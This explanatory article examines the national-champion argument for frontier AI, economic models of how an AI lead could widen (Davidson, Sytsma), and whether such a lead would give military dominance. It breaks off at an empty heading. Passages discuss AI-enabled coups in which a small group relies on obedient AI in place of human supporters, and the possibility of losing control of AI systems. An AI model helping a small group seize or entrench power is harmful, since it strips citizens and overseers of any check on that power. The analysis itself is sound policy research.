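# Control of frontier AI, concentration of power, and the case for national AI champions

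## The national-champion argument and the worry it raises

A national champion is a domestic firm that a government favours or shields from competition so that it can win abroad. In artificial intelligence (AI), the national-champion argument is that a country should back or protect its own leading AI companies because a rival's lead would be worse. Its supporters think that whoever controls the most capable AI systems will have a very large economic and military advantage. If they are right, the company or government in control would also have that advantage over people in its own country, and several of the argument's best-known advocates admit this.

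### What it takes to build a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan an experiment. Frontier labs are the companies and public bodies that train such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are Western examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one.

A lab trains a model by running huge amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network, a program with billions of numbers that the lab adjusts until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a thief who copied the files could skip the training. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

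Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that labs use to train and run models. Using more of it has reliably produced more capable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points to over a decade of evidence for these "scaling laws" (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026). Spending on compute has grown accordingly. When Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published *AI Nationalism* in June 2018, the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute, and he could still write that Germany, Singapore or Canada might in theory compete directly with the US and China. By 2025 the European Commission had announced a €20 billion initiative for "gigafactories" of 100,000 AI chips, but the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, judged that European spending was still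 far smaller than private plans in the US.

Skilled people are also scarce. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to leading-edge AI research, and perhaps 70,000 could understand it well enough to help turn it into products.

Advocates of a national lead disagree about which resource most limits AI development. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the largest projects to run short of industrial capacity first, above all the 100 gigawatts of electricity that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would need. He wrote this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. A government can hold a rival back by refusing to sell it chips if those are the bottleneck,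 but if electricity is, the country that builds power stations fastest has the edge. Aschenbrenner thought that China might well outbuild the US.

A lead can also shrink through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by trade, copying, theft or independent work. DeepSeek studied open models, trained its own with less computing power, and in January 2025 nearly matched the newest American reasoning models at a fraction of the cost, according to Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025).

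### The argument in four premises

Few advocates set the whole argument out in order. Its steps are these:

1. Frontier AI gives large economic and military power.
2. Most of that power goes to whoever leads.
3. A rival's lead would be worse than ours.
4. Backing or protecting domestic labs makes our lead likelier.

Supporters of national champions argue that their country should back or protect its own AI companies. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Paris can all make this argument, each with a different rival in mind.

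Amodei supports the first premise by imagining "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A nation that could run 100 million AI workers of that quality could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research, and others to intelligence and science. Amodei writes that AI would then be "the dominant source of military and economic power" for any nation, and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. Aschenbrenner's comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the US-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all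 intellectual work, could be just as decisive.

None of that establishes the second premise. A technology can be enormously powerful and still reach everybody within a few years, without giving anyone a lasting advantage. Most advocates argue that AI's advantage would last because of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which yields better AI systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI able to replace human researchers would fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, explain why the loop would favour the leader. Once AI does most of the research, a lab's progress depends on how good its existing models are at research. The leader has the best models, so it improves fastest and the gap widens. A small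 lead at the right moment could then become impossible to close.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for one possible outcome, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow complete world domination. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, use "decisive economic advantage" for another, in which a leader's economic lead feeds its own growth until the follower cannot catch up. The economic version is the weaker claim, because a country could fall permanently behind in income without being conquered.

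Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine", and they note that it depends on the builders being able to keep the system under control. They also describe a "replacement doctrine", whose holders expect AI to take over much of the work people now do, but not to let any one country prevail over the rest. Someone who holds this second view accepts much of premise 1 but rejects premise 2.

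The third premise concerns the rival, which for American advocates is the Chinese Communist Party. "If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all," Aschenbrenner writes, though he concedes that he does not know the party's intentions. He gives another reason to want a lead, one that has little to do with China's form of government. Whoever goes through an intelligence explosion may need to stop for, say, six months to make sure the systems are safe. A country could do that with a two-year lead but probably wouldn't with a lead of two months.

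Premise 4 is the loosest of the four, because "backing or protecting" covers a great many policies. Hogarth listed nine, roughly in order of how often governments had used them, starting with research grants and ending with nationalisation. Becoming a firm's main customer and blocking foreign takeovers fall in between. People who agree on the first three premises can want quite different policies. Amodei wants to deny chips to China and to let the US government block the release of a dangerous American model. Aschenbrenner's priority is to secure the labs against spies. Someone can also share the aim of staying ahead but reject national champions. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, held that dominant firms are poor at making breakthroughs. "We need to choose competition over national champions," she said, in remarks that Brookings quotes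 with approval.

Countries that are unlikely to lead in AI often pursue the more modest goal of sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state can use without permission from another state or a foreign company. The phrase comes from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, which defined it more loosely as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. The AI Now Institute observes that Nvidia stands to gain whenever a government adopts the idea.

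### The same power at home

Premises 1 and 2 apply to domestic targets as well as foreign ones. An AI system that could defeat another country's army could also police the streets of the country that owns it. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator might use such a system to put robotic police and soldiers under his sole command, carry out mass surveillance and run lie detection on every citizen, leaving "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". He has China in mind, but the mechanism would work the same way in any country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, but a ruler with such a system would no longer need them.

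Amodei takes the point further than most advocates and ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize or keep power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI second, non-democratic countries that host large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. He admits it is "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company". In his later essay, he says more bluntly that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

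He fears concentration of power, in which a few people can make decisions that bind many and little can check or remove them. Its most abrupt form would be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and its scenarios include established democracies. Pluralism is the view that power over AI should instead be spread among many independent holders who can check one another.

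The more strongly advocates of a national champion believe premises 1 and 2, the more urgent it seems to beat the rival, and the more dangerous it seems to hand the winning system to a few people at home. If they play down the premises to calm the domestic worry, they weaken the case for a champion by the same amount.

### Three questions that people run together

"Who leads in AI?" can have different answers depending on whether it refers to the leading country, the leading company within that country, or whoever commands the system inside the company or government that has it.

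A country can be home to a leading AI lab's researchers without controlling the lab. DeepMind was based in London and was arguably the most important AI lab in the world when Hogarth wrote about it in 2018, but Google had bought it in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth thought Britain would have been better off with an independent DeepMind, and he asked whether the government should try to reverse the sale. The Chinese government had favoured Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, but the company that startled American investors in January 2025 was DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

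The question of who commands the AI is the easiest to overlook, because it arises even after one country and one company have clearly won. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War fell out over the company's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Both sides were American and wanted the US ahead of China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) divides what was at stake into four questions: who has custody of a system, who may release it, who gets access to it, and who makes the final decision about its use. A government can acquire any of these powers without owning shares in the company.

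A balance of power between countries would not by itself protect people from their own governments. Amodei raises the possibility that several powers could have equally good AI, so that none could conquer the others but each could repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

### How the argument developed

The AI version of the argument took shape around 2017. That year China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and assigned fields to favoured companies, including autonomous driving to Baidu and medical imaging to Tencent. In November Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, told a security conference that the Chinese would soon catch up in AI and that "by 2025 they will be better than us." French President Emmanuel Macron said in a 2018 interview that "the winner takes all in this field" and that he wanted "to build champions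 here" (VentureBeat, *France, China, and Silicon Valley*).

American technology firms also used the rivalry with China in their own disputes with Washington. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, brought notes to a 2018 Senate hearing that included a reply to any proposal to break up his company: "US tech companies key asset for America, break up strengthens Chinese companies." In May 2019 his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said of China's technology giants that "these companies are not going to be broken up". AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of such statements, also includes a September 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials warned that antitrust law would help China. A week later it emerged that the signatories had ties to large technology companies. Those ties are a reason to ask for evidence beyond the signatories' word, though they don't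 make the warning wrong. President Biden had taken the opposite position that July, in an order that named domestic competition as the proper answer to foreign monopolies.

Hogarth was early to predict an arms race and "protectionist state action to support national champions", but he called nationalism "a dangerous path". He wanted AI to become a global public good eventually, with smaller countries protecting their own firms in the meantime. He also expected the US government to spare Google from antitrust action because of competition with China, but the Department of Justice later sued the company over its search monopoly and won.

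Zuckerberg's notes had concerned the fate of one company, but Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays said the stake was "whether freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond". The same year, Amodei wrote about democracies turning superiority in AI into a lasting advantage. The physicist Max Tegmark reports that Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente" and that others privately call it "crush China". He argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it would damage US security. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Amodei pressed for tighter chip controls, arguing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). Such controls would also slow his company's Chinese competitors. By June 2026 he was proposing a coalition of democracies that would share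 chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and require every member to reject AI-powered repression.

US policy moved in the same direction. The firms had first used the AI race to ward off regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, it later became a justification for subsidies, direct investment and export controls as well. President Trump's order of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up a voluntary 30-day pathway for labs to show the government new models before release. That month he also expressed interest in public equity stakes in the leading labs. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which The Cairo Review describes as a national champion.

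## Economic models of how a lead in AI could last

Premise 2 of the national-champion argument is that most of the power from frontier AI goes to whoever leads. In ordinary economic growth, a leading country keeps its proportional advantage or loses some of it to imitators, so anyone who accepts the premise needs to explain why AI would be different. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma built a mathematical model of a similar question in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) and ran it 4,000 times. Both conclude that a lead could widen by itself, depending mostly on whether rivals can copy faster than the leader pulls away.

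### Growth that speeds up

An economy that grows exponentially expands by the same percentage every year. Davidson estimates that national output has recently doubled roughly every 30 years. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, the US economy will still be eight times as large in a century.

He expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can take over both mental and physical work. At present a country can spend its output on machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. With AGI it could. Output would buy more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and the growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson calls this superexponential growth and illustrates it with a formula:

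Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting output and Y(t) is output after t years. The annual growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. If k is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the leader initially grows at 10% a year and the follower at 5%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
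|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 2 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year ten, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit. Davidson estimates that output would need to double every couple of years for one country to become the vast majority of the world economy. He thinks output could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The rest of his argument depends on accelerating growth, so it doesn't apply if those economists are right.

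### Trade and self-sufficiency

The two countries in the table do not interact. Real countries trade, and Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The US produces about 25% of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time and the US stopped trading with the rest, the other countries, which produce the remaining 75%, could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

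Davidson accepts this, which raises the threshold. A country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks a leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. (The calculation works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the US 73%. Its 25% share could not itself rise eightfold.) The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

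Davidson gives less weight to the objection that no country can make everything it needs. For example, without the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, the US would have to rediscover everything ASML knows. Davidson imagines that the US produces more than half of world output and that ending trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The US share would still be more than half, and at post-AGI growth rates its output might recover quickly. The US could also decouple gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

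This conclusion seems hasty, because the loss might not fall equally on everyone and a supplier with a monopoly could make threats of its own. In discussion after the essay came out, Davidson himself suggested that ASML could wait six months and do business with the runner-up. A critic replied that a company with superhuman AI might buy ASML, steal its data or outbid it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson still thought that the leader would need many months to rebuild what ASML has, which is a long time if its lead is only six months.

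### Copying as a brake

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that a leader has to discover. China and Japan grew much faster than the US for long periods because they could adopt what others had invented. Copying may be even easier in AI. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of performance against computing power, and Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model whose maker sells access to it, and they can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

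A government that wanted to stop this would have to block its own companies' sales, even though those sales make the country richer. In Davidson's example, American AI would be worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the US. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems to German manufacturers, whose staff would learn to build better robots in Germany. A single American company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several competed, the Germans might keep most of them.

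A country with one dominant AI company, or with a government that controlled all its AI companies, would be better placed to keep its lead than a country with a competitive industry. This is an argument for a national champion, though a worrying one. Davidson describes two situations in which a country might make the effort to block diffusion. In one, the US and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In the other, a small group has taken power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. The coup group would find it easier to block diffusion, since nobody at home could object to the lost trade.

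Some readers thought Davidson had given copying too much weight. Engineers take months to dismantle a product and work out how to make it. If AI were developing technology a hundred times faster than people do now, the product would be obsolete before they finished. Leaks might also stop, because few humans would know anything worth leaking. Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention. He assumed that Germany could buy good AI from somebody, while his critics assumed that the leader would keep its best systems to itself and that the next best would be far worse. Nobody has evidence from an economy growing at that speed to settle the disagreement.

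The last objection Davidson considers is about precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might never join the first bloc. Davidson mostly rejects the objection, because a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a group of countries together and a national government can prevent half of its own economy from breaking away. But one reader pointed out that a government's strength against its richest citizens comes largely from everyone else. If most people's work no longer mattered, it isn't clear what would stop the process from continuing inside the winning country.

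He concludes overall that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He also describes a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its share even after everyone else had caught up technologically.

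Davidson also considers whether a single company could come to own more than the rest of the world, and calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". Suppose the company acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots and had nine months before a rival matched its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to pass the $400 trillion or so that the rest of the world owns. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later added that he should have started counting after AI had finished rapidly improving itself, which makes faster doubling and the company's success more plausible.

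### RAND's model of two blocs

How strong does diffusion have to be to stop a lead from growing? Davidson doesn't give a number. Sytsma writes down a condition for it. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any job a person can. He tracks the gaps between them in logarithms, so that a gap of 0 means equality and every additional 0.69 means another doubling of the leader's advantage. The gaps are:

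- Δx, the quality of the AI technology
- Δz, how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy
- Δh, the hardware for running it
- Δκ, other capital such as buildings and machinery
- Δy, income per head, which follows from the rest

Three equations describe how the gaps change from year to year:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + βΔz

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. Each λ measures how the size of a gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, technology leaks to the follower and the gap shrinks; at −0.14, it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is how Sytsma models an intelligence explosion.

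The other letters link the gaps. Companies learn from using AI at scale (β), better AI gets more use (ρ), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (μ). The τ term applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware advantage allows. In that case Δh also replaces Δz in the first equation, because companies can't learn from using systems they can't run.

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and how fast investment follows productivity.

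| | Plenty of hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The gap widens if technology and use reinforce each other strongly enough | The gap widens if extra income buys enough hardware to relieve the shortage |
| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware, use and technology can reinforce one another after delays |

With plenty of hardware, a lead fades away only if two conditions both hold:

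λx + λz < 0

λxλz > βρ

For a small lead to fade, the sum must be negative, meaning that on balance the gaps in technology and use shrink when left alone. The product of the two leak rates must also exceed βρ, the strength of the feedback loop in which use improves AI and better AI gets used more. If either condition fails, even a tiny lead grows. A lead can therefore become permanent without an intelligence explosion, even while technology leaks steadily to the follower.

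One of Sytsma's scenarios shows how much hardware matters. He sets λx, λz and λh all at −0.15, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With unlimited hardware, the lead would grow because βρ (0.08) is greater than the product of the leak rates λx and λz (0.0225). But hardware is scarce in the scenario, so the lead fades if λx(λh + μ) is greater than βμ. The values are 0.015 and 0.01, so it does fade. If the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware (μ = 0.1), the values would be 0.0075 and 0.02, and the lead would grow. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back or protect it, depending on how fast the leader can add hardware. Slow investment delays the income gap but can't close it if technology and use are already reinforcing each other.

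### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, with every value equally likely. λx ranged from −0.30 to 0.50, λz from −0.36 to −0.09, and β and ρ from 0 to 1. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on computing infrastructure to something like wartime mobilisation.

The lead faded in about 21% of the 4,000 runs. In another 28%, it widened so slowly that the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51%, or 2,024 runs, the leader became at least a hundred times richer. A hundredfold gap requires a growth rate about 26 percentage points higher than the follower's every year for 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, from 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. It barely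 changed how often the lead faded.

The 51% figure depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of economic domination. About 62% of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. About 78% of them ended in such a gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the runs without an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82 gaps, reinvestment in hardware drove 80, and the loop between use and improvement drove two.

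The upper limit for λx is also uncertain, because it depends on an assumption about diffusion, which Davidson was least sure of. Sytsma starts from an estimate that better software doubles the effective power of AI hardware every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automating research would quadruple this rate, adding three times the original. He also supposes that half of software progress counts towards technology quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying 0.25, 0.5, 3 and 1.4 gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If rivals copied the whole speed-up, λx would be zero.

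The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. The product of their midpoints is 0.25, while the product of the leak rates is at most 0.11. So with plenty of hardware and average feedback, the follower can't catch up, whatever values are drawn for the other parameters. Sytsma acknowledges that these two feedbacks have no empirical precedent.

There is now some evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports METR's main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds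 Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

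Even so, faster research at Anthropic doesn't show that λx is positive, because λx describes the gap between leader and follower. A rival whose own AI doubled its pace of research would fall no further behind in time. The finding makes an intelligence explosion more plausible, but not necessarily one that benefits only the leader.

An earlier paper by Sytsma, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), compared an economy where AI agents can fully replace workers with one that uses AI only as a tool. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and was about 3.6 times larger by 2045. Its growth advantage reached 25 points or more, close to what a hundredfold gap requires, only where AI made up at least 90% of the research workforce. By this estimate, a country that refused to let AI replace workers would fall far behind, but by much less than a hundredfold.

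### Can a follower respond in time?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do about a growing gap. Once the leader's income reached five times the follower's, he changed the model's parameters for the rest of the run. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows both its research and its expansion. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He tested weak, medium and strong versions of each. The table shows how often they prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have opened by year 20.

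| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial stopped about a quarter of the gaps driven by an intelligence explosion if the follower began early enough, and Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. That conclusion fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than the runs without one, where strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, though those percentages come from only about 80 runs.

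The policies he tried did poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they were small. Medium denial lowers λx by only 0.04, so if λx starts at 0.3, the explosion continues with λx at 0.26.

In Sytsma's model, the follower is trying to slow the leader, so it needs to control something that the leader can't do without. With American chip controls on China, the country usually taken to be ahead is trying to hold back the one behind, which in the model's terms would widen the gap. The success rates in the table therefore don't show whether such controls work.

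### What a lead of six months is worth

People usually describe a lead in AI in months, but the size of the advantage also depends on how fast the technology is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every D months and the follower takes the same path L months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of four months for the chart before METR's November 2026 update. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the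 improvement was also getting harder to measure. The last column below shows a hypothetical case in which progress becomes much faster still.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The middle column is fairly reliable as arithmetic. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For a doubling time of four months, a change within that range would put the value of a six-month lead between 2.6 and 3.2. The time horizons themselves were much less certain.

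A factor of 2.8 in task length doesn't mean 2.8 times the power, though. Most of the progress has come on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and ordinary work is messier than a test. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

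Power also depends on how many copies of a model a country can run and on its other resources. A follower with slightly worse models but far more chips might get more done than the leader. If both countries' models can already do a job, the ability to handle longer jobs gives the leader no advantage on that job.

A lead of a few months can disappear if AI stops improving. Suppose capability doubles every month for a year and then levels off. A follower six months behind would have 1/64 of the leader's capability for the second half of that year, but would catch up six months after the year ended. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader has to acquire something that is slow to copy before the follower catches up, such as factories, hardware or a claim on new resources. Davidson similarly told his critics that if AI software levels off while robots and factories still need years to multiply,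 followers will have equally good AI for most of the period that decides who ends up rich.

Sytsma's equations assume that the follower's rate of catching up stays the same however far behind it is. He notes in a footnote that if a bigger gap made copying more rewarding and therefore faster, runs that now diverge without limit could settle at a large but finite gap.

### What the equations leave out

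Sytsma lists his simplifications in an appendix, and they don't all bias his results in the same direction. His main model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. When he relaxes this assumption, a permanent lead is still possible, but the feedback is weaker for as long as people do much of the work. He also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. A leader that had to slow down because its systems were unsafe, or that lost control of them, would follow a different path from any of the 4,000.

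Sytsma's model has no explicit trade between the two blocs and no other countries. That leaves out Davidson's German manufacturer and ASML, and any alliance the follower might form. Governments don't react either, except in runs where Sytsma makes the follower intervene. He also leaves open whether a much richer bloc could force a poorer one to do anything.

His model has no competing companies in it, so it can't show whether backing one AI lab works better than letting several compete, and Premise 4 needs separate evidence. The model also doesn't track how income is divided within the leading bloc. Sytsma points out that if AI can do every job, people's economic value comes only from what they own, and their income comes only from that property or from transfers. A country could become a hundred times richer per head than its rival while most of its citizens owned almost nothing.

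## Would an AI lead give military dominance?

Sytsma left open whether a bloc that became a hundred times richer than its rival could force the rival to do anything. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of North Korea in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they have little ability to coerce its government on anything it cares about. North Korea has nuclear weapons, so an invader could lose cities.

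A decisive strategic advantage therefore takes more than wealth. As Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a country seeking one would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. They think it is far from clear that any country could do this. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, is much more confident and writes that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He proposes a deal with China rather than conquest. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted limits on the spread of the technology.

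### Four military uses of an AI lead

AI is already changing cyber operations. The Cairo Review cites June 2026 reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. To disarm a rival with a cyberattack, an attacker would have to enter its most important networks, stay there unnoticed and shut them down at the right moment. The rival could meanwhile patch the flaws, hunt for intruders with its own AI and keep vital systems off the internet. The attacker couldn't rehearse on the real networks, because the rival might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might at least delay a response, which would help an attacker that needed time to do something else.

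The leader could also use AI to invent weapons. Forethought expects AI to speed up progress less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and many weapons need extensive testing. Turning a good design into a working force would also take time. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon points out that somebody has to build the factories, and that people who disagree have to make thousands of small decisions about production, training and use. During that time a rival could steal the designs. Fearon worries more about AI helping terrorists make biological and chemical weapons, and a lead over China would do little to prevent that.

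In intelligence and planning, the leader would have to find what its rival was hiding and predict what the rival would do next. A general can defeat prediction by privately tossing a coin to choose where to attack, and wars depend on too many small events for anyone to forecast them precisely. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, claims only that AI could map millions of ways a crisis might escalate, without predicting which one will happen. AI is more promising for finding things, because the US probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. If AI could suddenly read them all, other countries might not notice the change, so they wouldn't know to hide their forces better.

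The most direct way to turn an economic lead into a military one would be to mass-produce drones, missiles and satellites. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. His figures for two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up about half of one company's spending and 70% of the other's. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and parts. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper too. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. He also assumes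 that the rival's costs stay the same, but they would fall too if the rival's AI were nearly as good.

### How quickly armed forces absorb AI

Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities. He expects people to trust a new use of AI too much at first and, once it has improved, too little. Too much trust could be disastrous. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, but an officer who trusted the system more might have passed on the warning.

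Technical superiority doesn't guarantee political control either. The US had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. These objections are strongest where a military has to adopt AI through its existing officers and procurement offices. A leader that could build a new robotic force alongside the old one would avoid some of the delay, but it would still have to test the force and decide to rely on it.

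### Nuclear retaliation

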